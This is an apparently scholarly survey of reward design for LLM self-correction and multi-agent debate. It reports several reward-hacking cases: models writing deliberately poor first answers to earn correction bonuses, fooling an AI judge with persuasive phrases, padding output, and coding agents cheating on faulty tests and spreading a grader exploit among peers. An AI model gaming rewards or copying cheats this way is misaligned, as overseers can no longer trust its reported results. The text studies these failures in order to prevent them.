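An agent that knows the answer earns $1+w$ by giving it twice and $1+a$ by first giving a wrong answer and then correcting it. The deliberate mistake earns more whenever $a$ is greater than $w$. With $a = 0.5$ and $w = 0$, agent D in the pen example earns 1 for answering 12 both times, but would earn 1.5 for answering 15 first and then 12.

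This assumes that the agent always recovers from its deliberate mistake and never abandons a right answer. Suppose instead that it recovers with probability $q$, and that after starting with a right answer it makes a harmful revision with probability $h$. Starting wrong then earns $q(1+a)$ on average, and starting right earns $1 + w - h(1+a)$. The mistake pays if

$$q + h > \frac{1+w}{1+a}$$

SCoRe's rewards correspond to $a = 10$ and $w = 1$, which puts the threshold at 2/11, or about 18%. If every part of the exchange received credit for the total reward, an agent would gain from making a mistake whenever its chance of correcting it was above this threshold.

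SCoRe appears to avoid this because the update for each attempt uses only that attempt's own reward, so the bonus for a correction never directly reinforces the wrong answer that made it possible. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, as we would expect if the model was not making mistakes on purpose. Kumar and colleagues also tried passing 80% of the second attempt's reward back to the first, and the model again stopped revising. But that test used $\alpha = 1$, so a deliberate mistake would have lowered the first attempt's total reward anyway, from 1.8 for two right answers to 1.6 for a mistake followed by a correction.

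Standard GRPO, by contrast, would give a wrong first answer the same advantage as the correction that follows it. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny bonus can have a large effect. If three responses give the right answer both times and earn 1, while a fourth makes a mistake, corrects it and earns 1.1, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. These are the same advantages as when one response in four is right and the rest are wrong. If the model occasionally makes a mistake and corrects it, training will make the whole sequence more likely, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

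Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, observed this in a model that writes code to reproduce a chart. The model sees a picture of the chart and writes a program, then sees the image its program produced and revises the code. Each version gets a score, $R_1$ or $R_2$, for how closely it matches the original. The reward was

$$R = R_2 + \gamma R_1 + \eta\,\mathbf{1}[R_2 > R_1]$$

where the last term pays $\eta$ if the second version scores higher than the first. The table gives results for three settings, with scores out of 100 for how well the chart's elements match.

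| Payment for first version ($\gamma$) | Improvement bonus ($\eta$) | First score | Final score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |

When the model received the bonus but no reward for its first version, it learned to write very poor first programs, and the share that ran fell from 91.8% to 64.5%. The final score hardly changed. Anyone who looked only at the final score and the share of charts improved would have concluded that the model had become excellent at correcting itself.

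A model working alone that makes a deliberate mistake mainly wastes its first attempt. In a discussion, the other agents read that attempt. Hao and colleagues found that agents seldom answer correctly when most of their peers are wrong, so a few deliberate mistakes could mislead the rest of the group. Discussion may also make the exploit safer for the agent using it, because its peers' correct answers would help it recover.

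### What the missing payment does

Reinforcement-learning researchers faced a version of this problem before language models. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discussed a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for moving toward a goal and not penalized for moving away. Their solution, potential-based reward shaping, assigns a number called a potential to every state and rewards the agent at each step by the change in potential, adjusted if later rewards count for less. They proved that adding rewards of this form doesn't change which policies are optimal.

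In an exchange with two answers, the potential could be 0 before the first answer, $a c_1$ after it and $a c_2$ after the second. The agent then receives two payments:

$$(a c_1 - 0) + (a c_2 - a c_1) = a c_2$$

The middle terms of the sum cancel. Adding the ordinary reward for the final answer gives $(1+a)c_2$, however the agent reached that answer. In the usual form of the theorem, the potential also returns to zero at the end. Leaving that step out here only multiplies the final-answer reward by $1+a$, which doesn't change which behaviour gets the most reward.

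A correction bonus on its own includes the second reward but not the first, $a c_1$, which the agent would have received for being right immediately. Without that reward to cancel it, the term $-a c_1$ penalizes correct first answers. Adding a reward of $w$ for a correct first answer reduces this penalty. At $w = a$, the agent gains nothing from a deliberate mistake, and above that it does better to be right from the start.

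Over more rounds, the same cancellation protects against an agent that switches back and forth between good and bad answers, because every gain from a correction is offset by an earlier loss. Tang and colleagues' bonus lacks this protection because it rewards improvement but doesn't penalize getting worse. If they gave it after every round of a longer exchange, an agent could collect it repeatedly by switching back and forth.

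The complete sum removes the exploit, but under GRPO it can also stop the bonus from encouraging revision. If GRPO gives the whole response a reward of $(1+a)c_2$, the factor $1+a$ disappears when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, and the advantages are the same as with no bonus. To have an effect, the bonus must go to the separate turns that earned it, as in SCoRe. The theorem also covers only which policies are optimal, not which one training will find. Answering well and then repeating the answer is optimal under a final-answer reward, so potential-based shaping does not rule out behaviour collapse.

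### Removing the incentive

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the first answer with $\gamma = 0.5$ eliminated the deliberately bad programs, but also most of the useful revision. The model repeated its first program in 55.6% of cases, and as many charts got worse as got better. Some incentive to make mistakes remained. Lowering the first score by $d$, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduces the reward by $0.5d$ but can earn the bonus of 0.1, so a deliberate flaw would still increase the total reward if $d$ were less than 0.2. The model apparently didn't learn to exploit this, perhaps because it rarely improved a program that already worked.

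Penalising agents for changing a right answer to a wrong one doesn't deter deliberate mistakes, because an agent that starts wrong has no right answer to lose. It even makes starting wrong slightly more attractive, since an honest agent that starts right risks the penalty. The penalty can still be worthwhile, because much of SCoRe's gain on mathematics came from fewer of these harmful revisions. But an agent can also avoid the penalty by never revising, which leaves its wrong answers uncorrected.

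Rewarding good behaviour only when the final answer is correct, which is called gating, doesn't remove the incentive to make deliberate mistakes either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends gating after describing an agent that collected behavioural rewards while its accuracy fell. But a model that makes a deliberate mistake and then corrects it still ends with the right answer, so it still gets the reward.

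A more direct remedy is to stop the first answer from earning the bonus. SCoRe's first stage does this with its penalty for drifting from the original model. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that this failed on smaller models. Their second answers overlapped so much with their first that the penalty restricted changes to both. The penalty term grew uncontrollably, the reward fell toward zero and training collapsed.

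Tang and colleagues instead had the model write one first program and several revisions of it, then trained only on the revisions, so a bad first program got no credit. The model improved 14.4% of charts and made 8.4% worse, but its final score of 82.6 was lower than the 83.9 from ordinary training. A second stage, which trained both versions using only the final score and no correction bonus, raised the score to 86.0, their best result. When they put the bonus and the reward for the first version back into the second stage, the model repeated its code 81.1% of the time.

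*ScRPO* (2025) collects a model's wrong solutions in a pool and gives them back to the model to correct, rewarding only the correction. The prompt tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, so the model practices repairing mistakes but not detecting them. In a discussion, an agent usually has to do both. Practice on stored mistakes also may not carry over to new ones. One of Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuned models repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, almost as many as SCoRe, but when it revised its own programs, their accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

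Researchers can track first-answer accuracy during training with any reward. Abbasloo and Cheng, who saw the exploit in their own system, compare that accuracy at the same training step across runs with different rewards. This helps because training usually improves first answers, so a bonus could slow the improvement without making accuracy fall. Tracking takes little extra work where an answer key exists. However, it only detects the problem, and researchers still have to change the reward and retrain the model to fix it.

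### Corrections without an answer key

All of these rewards require knowing which answers are right. Open-ended writing often has no answer key, and if another model acts as the judge, the model being trained can learn to exploit it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against such an evaluator became more accurate at first, then much less accurate while its reward kept rising. It had learned to get wrong solutions approved by adding phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

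Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to get the reward signal from inside the model. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). These activations may contain information about whether a claim is true even when the model does not express it in words. To train the probes, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims in text written by Gemma 3 12B, using web search, and grade attempts to correct the false ones.

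One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's writing and a second estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma chooses in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a response. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward multiplies this score by the original Gemma model's ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic. The researchers steered training toward a fixed ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions, because retractions are easier and might otherwise have dominated.

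The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempted corrections. Only 13 percentage points of this reduction came from directly fixing or retracting claims. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the text as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the text more accurate, and 10 came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model made roughly 31% fewer false claims, so much of the benefit did not depend on the reward.

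The 10-point improvement also suggests that the model wasn't making deliberate mistakes. If it had planted errors in order to correct them, it would have made more false claims before any correction, but it made fewer. It also didn't improve by saying less, since it made about 63 claims per response both before and after training. The training scored only the responses to flagged claims, so the original errors earned no direct credit, much as in Tang and colleagues' first stage.

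The probes' main advantage is their low cost. Running them over 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini check every response would have cost $344,000. The probes were also better at choosing the best of 256 attempted corrections. Their choices were successful nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's own written judgments.

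The system still missed 44% of false claims. Of those it caught, it corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. About one in seven flagged claims was actually supported, and changing those claims would be harmful. The evaluation also used the same Gemini grading set-up that had produced the probes' training data, so systematic grading errors could affect both, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

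Training against a probe also rewards the model for evading it by writing responses that score well without being accurate. Prasad and colleagues reduce this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model can't raise its score just by changing its own activations. It can still affect the score through the text that the frozen copy reads. They found no sign of evasion after 360 steps, but acknowledge that it might appear with more training.

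## Crediting an agent for its effect on the others

A correction bonus rewards an agent only for changing its own answer, so in the pen example A would get nothing for a first message that persuaded B. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to reward this kind of help by training small language models on whole discussions and making part of each agent's reward depend on what the other agents answered next.

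### Scoring an answer by what follows it

In MAPoRL, a discussion runs for a fixed number of turns, and a trained verifier scores each answer from 0 to 1. To build the verifier for grade-school mathematics, Park and colleagues had the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3-mini write 100 solutions to each of 7,463 questions. They selected 20 right and 20 wrong solutions per question and trained a copy of the model to predict from the text whether a solution ends in the right answer. The verifier classified 91% of solutions correctly. Its score estimates the probability that the final answer is right, so it doesn't directly measure the reasoning.

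Let $v_{t,a}$ be the score of agent $a$'s answer at turn $t$, and $\bar v_t$ the average score of all the agents at that turn. In a discussion of $T$ turns, what Park and colleagues call the influence-aware reward is

$$R_{t,a} = \frac{v_{t,a} + \gamma\,\bar v_{t+1} + \gamma^2\,\bar v_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t}\,\bar v_T}{1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-t}}$$

This is a weighted average of the answer's own score and the group's later scores. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later scores count.

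In the pen example, with a perfect verifier and $\gamma = 1$, two of the four agents are right in the second round, so $\bar v_2 = 0.5$. The first messages of A and D were right and earn (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, while those of B and C were wrong and earn (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. All four agents get the same credit for the later answers, regardless of how their messages affected those answers. The formula can reward useful messages only over many discussions, if better answers tend to follow them.

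It is also unclear whether the published results test this formula. Park and colleagues define a simpler variant that averages only an agent's own current and later scores, and they mention that variant in their training settings.

### Payments for revising and for persuading

MAPoRL can add four incentives to the verifier's score. Two, $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, depend on how an agent revises its own answer. The other two, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, depend on how the majority answer among the other agents changes after the agent responds.

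| What changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's answer, when most others were right | $-\alpha_1$ | $+\alpha_1$ |
| Agent's answer, when most others were wrong | $-\alpha_0$ | $+\alpha_0$ |
| Others' majority, after the agent answered right | $-\beta_1$ | $+\beta_1$ |
| Others' majority, after the agent answered wrong | $-\beta_0$ | $+\beta_0$ |

Park and colleagues intend $\alpha_1$ to reward accepting correct information and $\alpha_0$ to reward finding the right answer when most peers are wrong. $\beta_1$ rewards persuading others with a right answer, and $\beta_0$ rewards a wrong answer that still contains something useful. The reward for a revision goes to the new answer, while the reward for influence goes to the earlier answer that the others read.

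For each agent in the pen example, the majority is that of the other three:

| Agent | Own answer | Majority of the other three | For revising | For influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 → 15 | 15 → 12 | $-\alpha_0$ | $+\beta_1$ |
| B | 15 → 12 | 12 → 15 | $+\alpha_1$ | $-\beta_0$ |
| C | 15 → 15 | 12 → 12 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 12 → 12 | 15 → 15 | 0 | 0 |

A receives $\beta_1$ because B's correction changed the majority among B, C and D. D gave the same right answer as A in the first round but receives nothing, because A's mistake offset B's correction and left the majority among A, B and C unchanged. B loses $\beta_0$ for A's mistake, while C, which gave the same wrong answer as B in the first round, loses nothing.

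None of this depends on which agent persuaded which. B may have corrected itself without help, as some of Hao and colleagues' agents did when they reconsidered alone.

The incentive $\beta_0$ can make the reward for a wrong answer higher than for a right one. In one setting that Park and colleagues tested, $\beta_0$ was 2 and $\beta_1$ was 0. An agent whose peers were about to correct themselves would then receive 2 for having been wrong and give up a verifier score of at most 1.

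The revision rewards have a loophole too. Suppose an agent corrects its answer and later returns to the wrong one. If most of its peers are right when it makes the correction but wrong when it switches back, it gains $\alpha_1$ and loses $\alpha_0$. With $\alpha_1 = 2$ and $\alpha_0 = 0$, another tested setting, it nets 2 and ends with the answer it started with. If the majority moves the other way, the agent loses 2. The gain and loss cancel only if the two alphas are equal or most peers are right both times or wrong both times. Equal alphas still leave an incentive to start with a deliberate mistake, although Park and colleagues trained only the answers after the first turn in their main experiment.

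### Why train the agents together

Park and colleagues use a simple game to explain why training one agent at a time may fail. In a two-turn version, each of two agents can work alone and earn $R_{ind}$ per turn, or collaborate and earn a smaller amount, $R_{col}$, in the first turn. If both collaborate in the first turn, each earns a larger reward, $R_{syn}$, in the second. Otherwise each earns $R_{ind}$ again. If the partner collaborates with probability $p$, collaborating is worthwhile when

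$$p\,(R_{syn} - R_{ind}) \ge R_{ind} - R_{col}$$

With rewards of 0.6 for working alone, 0.45 for collaborating and 1 for joint success, $p$ must be at least 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, so an agent that trains beside a fixed partner that collaborates 30% of the time will learn to work alone. The result can be different if both agents adapt. Park and colleagues prove that, for agents with a small and shrinking preference for random choices, both settle on collaborating when $R_{syn}$ exceeds both $3R_{ind} - 2R_{col}$ and $2R_{ind} - R_{col}$. Here those amounts are 0.9 and 0.75, and $R_{syn}$ is 1, so the condition holds.

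A real discussion has far more than two possible actions, and reading a peer's answer doesn't necessarily lower an agent's accuracy at first. But the game shows how a useful skill can look worthless to an agent whose partners don't have it yet.

### What the training changed

Park and colleagues trained pairs of Phi-3-mini agents over three turns, then tested groups of three. The groups' first answers to the mathematics questions were right 67.7% of the time. The rates below come from the published shares of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

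| Agents and turn | Accuracy afterwards | Correction rate | Harmful-revision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, turn 2 | 68.8% | 32% | 13% |
| Untrained, turn 3 | 64.0% | 16% | 14% |
| Trained, turn 2 | 79.7% | 44% | 3% |
| Trained, turn 3 | 80.9% | 18% | 3% |

The untrained agents gained about one point in the second turn and lost almost five in the third. Training made the agents better at keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones in the second turn, and more of the gain came from keeping right answers.

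On a language test in which agents judge whether one statement follows from another, untrained groups' scores fell from 48.2% to 46.8% over the discussion, while trained groups reached 53.2%. Here the trained agents made more harmful revisions in the second turn than the untrained agents (8.6% of all answers compared with 7.2%), but they also made more corrections, by a larger margin (12.7% compared with 7.6%).

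When Park and colleagues gave the trained models the questions without discussion, accuracy was about the same as before training. The models had therefore learned something about using the discussion, not more mathematics. Part of what they learned may have been to trust the verifier. The prompt for later turns includes the verifier's score for each agent's answer and a statement that the scores are generally reliable. Since the verifier is right about 91% of the time, an agent could improve a lot by adopting the highest-scoring answer without judging any of the arguments.

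The skill carried over between the tests, though with smaller gains. Agents trained on the language test reached 72.0% in mathematics after three turns, and those trained on mathematics reached 50.7% on the language test. Imitation worked less well than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on 1,280 of the best discussions between untrained models lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

The models also learned to exploit the verifier. At first they wrote very short answers with hardly any reasoning. Park and colleagues penalised answers under 50 tokens, but on the language test the models then padded their answers with meaningless text. Adding a prompt that checked whether an answer contained proper reasoning largely solved this.

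### Did the extra incentives help?

Park and colleagues tested each incentive by setting it to 2 and the other incentive in its pair to 0. For each, they calculated the share of cases that changed from wrong to right minus the share that changed from right to wrong. In their tables, the headings for the two differences seem to be swapped, one difference doesn't match the shares it comes from, and one share (0.0686) seems to be ten times too large. The table below shows the recalculated differences in percentage points, using 0.69% for that share.

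| Incentive | Change it rewards | Net change without it | Net change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1$ | Agent improves, most others right | 17.57 | 19.24 |
| $\alpha_0$ | Agent improves, most others wrong | 6.81 | 6.78 |
| $\beta_1$ | Others improve after a right answer | 1.51 | 1.61 |
| $\beta_0$ | Others improve after a wrong answer | −2.27 | −1.99 |

Only $\alpha_1$ made a difference of more than 0.3 points. The gain came because agents that were already right and agreed with the majority abandoned their answers about half as often. The agents didn't become easier to persuade, since wrong agents joined a right majority slightly less often (21.9% of cases, down from 22.9%).

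Park and colleagues report that $\alpha_0$ improved its target by 2.57%, but that figure depends on the difference that doesn't match its underlying shares. They also report that $\beta_0$ improved the influence of wrong answers by 17.2%, but that is the change for right answers, from 1.51 to 1.77 points. With $\beta_0$, peers corrected themselves after a wrong answer in 1.6% of cases, down from 2.3%. The net figure improved only because right majorities also turned wrong less often. Park and colleagues describe the additional gain as relatively modest in their three-turn tests, where they raised all four incentives together. The case for MAPoRL therefore rests mainly on training agents in discussions with a verifier, and much less on rewarding them for influence.

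### Re-running the discussion

To find out whether a message caused a change, researchers can compare what happened with what happens when the message is missing or different. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, remove a whole agent. Their system has a Thinker, which writes some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. The Solver also answers the question alone, and the Thinker's credit is the joint result minus the solo result:

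$$\Delta = R_{joint} - R_{solo}$$

If the Solver is right with or without the Thinker, the Thinker gets 0, whereas a shared reward would credit it for work that made no difference. If the Solver would have been right alone but the Thinker misled it, the Thinker's credit is negative.

Compared with a shared reward under GRPO, this raised accuracy on MATH500, a test of competition-style mathematics problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 points for the four models tested. Across all the tests, it did better in 13 comparisons and worse in 5. One model scored 12.5 points lower on a set of competition problems. The extra solo answers also take more computation, which the comparisons don't account for.

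Removing an agent measures the value of its presence, but not whether its message was better than others it might have written. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace a single message to measure this. Their method, C3, returns to the point where an agent was about to write, samples several alternative messages, and runs the rest of the exchange several times after each. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the alternatives.

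Suppose C3 compares A's correct first message with an alternative A might have written, and scores each by whether B ends up right. If B is right in three of four runs after the original message and one of four after the alternative, the credits are +0.5 and −0.5. If B is right in three of four runs after each message, both credits are zero, because B would probably have corrected itself anyway. MAPoRL's $\beta_1$ could reward A in both cases.

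Many systems avoid these extra runs by using a learned model to predict a message's value. In a two-agent system, C3 used four runs per message to rank the alternatives. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with those from 16 separate runs, compared with 0.29 for a learned model's rankings. Rankings from two sets of 16 runs had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so 0.69 is close to the best one could expect.

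Better credit assignment also improved the agents' performance. After training with C3, the two-agent system solved 82.8% of MATH500 under a tight length limit, compared with 69.3% for MAPPO, the kind of algorithm MAPoRL uses. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Liang and colleagues, gives every message the same group score to avoid designing a reward for each agent. Its method reached 74.5%. C3's advantage was much smaller with longer answers. It improved the starting model by an average of 2.3 points across four tests, compared with 1.2 for MAPPO.

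The signal is weaker in longer exchanges. When the researchers split the runs in half and compared how each half ranked the opening messages, the correlation was 0.64 with two agents in a chain, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. This was mainly because the choice of opening message hardly affected the final result in the longest chain. The method also takes more computation as the number of messages and the length of the exchange grow, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey that found no other method in its collection giving this kind of credit to single messages. The re-runs are exact only if the system records everything that the later agents read, including tool results.

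C3 can show that a message helped, but not that it contained a good argument. If A wrote "trust me, it's 12" and B believed it, A would earn as much as it would for a careful calculation with the same effect.

### Rewarding useful information

Another approach is to reward a message for what a rational reader could learn from it, whether or not the actual readers respond. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CoSIR. The agents train on a simple task in which a team must choose the best of four options. Each option has five ratings of −1, 0 or +1, and the option with the highest total is best. No agent sees all the ratings, so the agents have to share ratings and ask for missing ones.

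Because the task is so simple, a program can calculate how likely each option is to be best given what an agent has been told. It considers all possible tables with a single winner and keeps those that match the ratings the agent knows. The fraction in which an option wins is its probability. If $P_i$ is the probability that agent $i$'s information gives to the option that is actually best, the team's surprisal is

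$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P_i$$

The value of a statement is the number of bits by which it lowers $\Phi$. Suppose there are only two options, X and Y, with one rating each. Before a reader knows either rating, X and Y are equally likely to be best, so the surprisal is one bit. If a teammate reports that X is rated +1, Y must be lower, because the program excludes ties. X is now certain to be best, so the statement is worth one bit. If the teammate instead reports that X is rated 0, the statement is worth nothing, because Y is still equally likely to be −1 or +1.

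The value also depends on what each listener already knows. In an example from Chen, Lin and colleagues, a rating raises the probability that two listeners each assign to the right option from 1/4 to 1/2. Each listener gains one bit, so the statement is worth two bits. The reward is 2 × 0.7 − 0.01 = 1.39, because the training environment randomly withholds 30% of ordinary messages from each listener and subtracts 0.01 for every statement. Repeating a rating that everyone already knows has a reward of −0.01.

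An agent can't earn this reward by guessing, because a rating must be both true and supported by something the agent saw or heard. Invented ratings incur a further penalty of 0.04. The reward also limits the penalty for true statements that mislead temporarily. For example, if the best option has one poor rating, sharing that rating first may lower the option's probability, but the agent loses only the 0.01 charge.

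CoSIR scores requests and private answers separately. For a request, the agent earns the value that a truthful reply would have, up to two bits, whether or not the teammate replies. The reward is lower if the teammate may not get another turn, and zero if the agent repeats a request that is still unanswered. In a private answer, the agent chooses an option and gives the total known rating for each one. It earns the probability that its choice is best given its own information, plus the fraction of its totals that are correct. An agent can therefore earn a high reward for a wrong choice if the evidence it had favoured that choice, whereas an outcome reward would give it nothing.

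Chen, Lin and colleagues trained three models this way and tested them on seven other collaboration tasks, including mathematics problems and questions whose evidence is split between agents. They also trained each model on the same training task while rewarding only the team's final outcome. The table shows average scores across the seven test tasks.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Information rewards |
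|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

The information rewards did better than the outcome reward in 19 of the 21 comparisons and tied in one. Some of this advantage could come from giving more feedback, rather than from rewarding the right things. At each turn, CoSIR scores 16 possible messages and assigns the rewards to the relevant parts of each, while the outcome reward gives one result to a whole discussion.

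Trained agents also shared more of the facts that only they knew. In one test, a team had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies. Two agents in the untrained Qwen3-8B team never shared their private information that one site had lost its backup generator and another had a full staff, and all four agents chose a warehouse with half its roof missing. The trained agents shared both facts in the first round and chose the right site. Across all discussions of this kind, the share of private facts that Qwen3-8B agents disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3%.

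A separate model checked the discussions for failures. It flagged agents ignoring a teammate's input in 22.8% of them, down from 26.3%, but withholding information about as often as before (18.7%, compared with 18.5%). The larger limitation is that the method requires a task in which a program has access to every relevant fact. In an argument about history or the design of an experiment, nobody can list all the possible tables.

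### When agents copy cheating

Rewarding influence depends on a verifier that can recognise a good result. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how agents influence one another when the verifier can't. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave coding agents problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

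When working alone, 7% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' submissions, in which an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. With a single example in view, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%, and the share of GPT-5.6 Terra agents rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

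The agents may have taken the label as permission or copied the only method they saw that passed the tests. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so approval matters, but most agents copied the method without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

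Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours without labels. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. Agents were more likely to keep cheating when they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty.

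Honest agents could also influence their teammates, but timing mattered. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82% copied one that the record had already marked as accepted.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. A Google DeepMind case study quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a similar case in which nobody planted the cheat. A group of 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematics problems when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the other 34.

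Vaid's agents were not being trained, but influence rewards based on the same faulty check could make this behaviour worse. Suppose an agent cheats and all its teammates copy it. With $\gamma = 1$, MAPoRL's influence-aware formula would average the agent's score of 1 for passing with a score of 1 for its teammates' later success, giving it the maximum of 1. An agent that reported the fault and persuaded everyone to stop would earn 0. If most of its teammates had already passed by cheating and its warning made them withdraw, it would also lose $\beta_0$.

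More accurate credit assignment wouldn't solve this problem. C3 would reward the cheat because it did cause the teammates to pass. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. An influence reward would similarly need to score the teammates' later answers with a check that the copied method can't exploit.

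## Training a model to hold or yield when challenged

A reward for influence trains the agent that sends a message, but the agent reading it still has to decide whether to change its answer. The reader can fail by giving up a right answer when challenged (capitulation) or by keeping a wrong answer against a correct challenge (stubbornness). Two methods from 2026 train models to make this decision better. One rewards only correct answers, while the other also rewards the model for judging the challenge correctly.

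### Rewarding the answer after a disagreement

*Learning from Self-Debate* introduced the simpler method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, in January 2026. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and each earns +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The training program drops problems on which all eight earn the same reward. From the rest, it picks two solutions to the same problem and puts them into a new prompt, presenting one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. The prompt contains instructions to find where the two solutions conflict, explain any errors, and then either switch answers or defend the original one. The model writes four or eight new solutions, which again earn +1 or −1.

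The researchers tried two ways of choosing the pair. Random pairing takes any two solutions, which may agree. Frequency-based pairing takes one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, so the two always disagree. The program shuffles their order so that the model can't learn to pick an answer by its position, which it could otherwise do because the most common answer is usually more likely to be right.

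All the new solutions respond to the same pair, so those that resolve the conflict correctly get a higher advantage than those that don't, even though nothing in this reward refers to holding or yielding. The first solutions form a separate group and get no credit for what follows, so the model gains nothing by deliberately making a mistake and correcting it later.

The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests for groups of five agents that vote before and after one round of discussion. Ordinary training uses the same optimiser and problems as self-debate training, but no pairs. The self-debate figures are for frequency-based pairing.

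| Model | Training | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Random pairing reached 60.0% on the largest model, so having pairs matters more than how they are chosen. The method takes extra computation, but the 4-billion-parameter model still reached 55.8% when trained for 125 steps instead of 200. For that model, changes from wrong to right rose from 5.3% to 9.4%, and changes from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. The improvement in discussion carried over only weakly to other subjects. On four tests of common sense, preferences and medicine, discussion added 0.2 points to the trained model's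 vote.

The trained agents could still mislead one another. In one case, the agents had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. One of five agents went on to identify the coefficient of k and answered 2. After discussion, more agents switched to that answer. The researchers suspect that long wrong solutions dominate what the agents read, since wrong answers in this case initially averaged about 7,100 tokens, compared with about 2,200 for right ones. A judge model scored the trained agents' critiques at only 3.7 out of 9, up from 3.2.

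### Arguing against its own answer

In November 2026, Abbasloo and Cheng proposed rewarding the decision to hold or yield more directly, with a method called Self-Disagreement. A model first answers a question. In a separate context, the same model receives the question, this answer, and instructions to argue against the answer even if it seems correct. Back in its first role, the model reads the challenge, judges whether the challenge's final answer is correct, and gives its own final answer.

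The model never sees the reference answer, so it can't reserve weak objections for correct answers. Training also never updates the model on the challenges it writes. If it did, the model could learn to write weak challenges that are easy to judge. Still, a jury of three other models found that about a third of the challenges either ended on the same answer or raised only general doubts.

Let $c_T$ and $c_S$ be 1 if the first and final answers are right and 0 otherwise, and let $c_v$ be 1 if the ruling is right. The reward is

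$$R = \beta c_S + 0.4\,c_v + c_T - 0.5\,\text{cap} - 0.5\,\text{stub}$$

where cap is 1 for capitulation and stub is 1 for stubbornness. The multiplier $\beta$ is 2 if both the first answer and the challenge were wrong, because the model then has to find the right answer instead of choosing it. Otherwise it is 1. If the program can't read the first answer or the ruling, the whole reward becomes −0.75.

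| First answer | Challenge | Final answer | Reward, ruling right | Reward, ruling wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right (held) | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (capitulation) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (yielded) | 1.4 | 1.0 |
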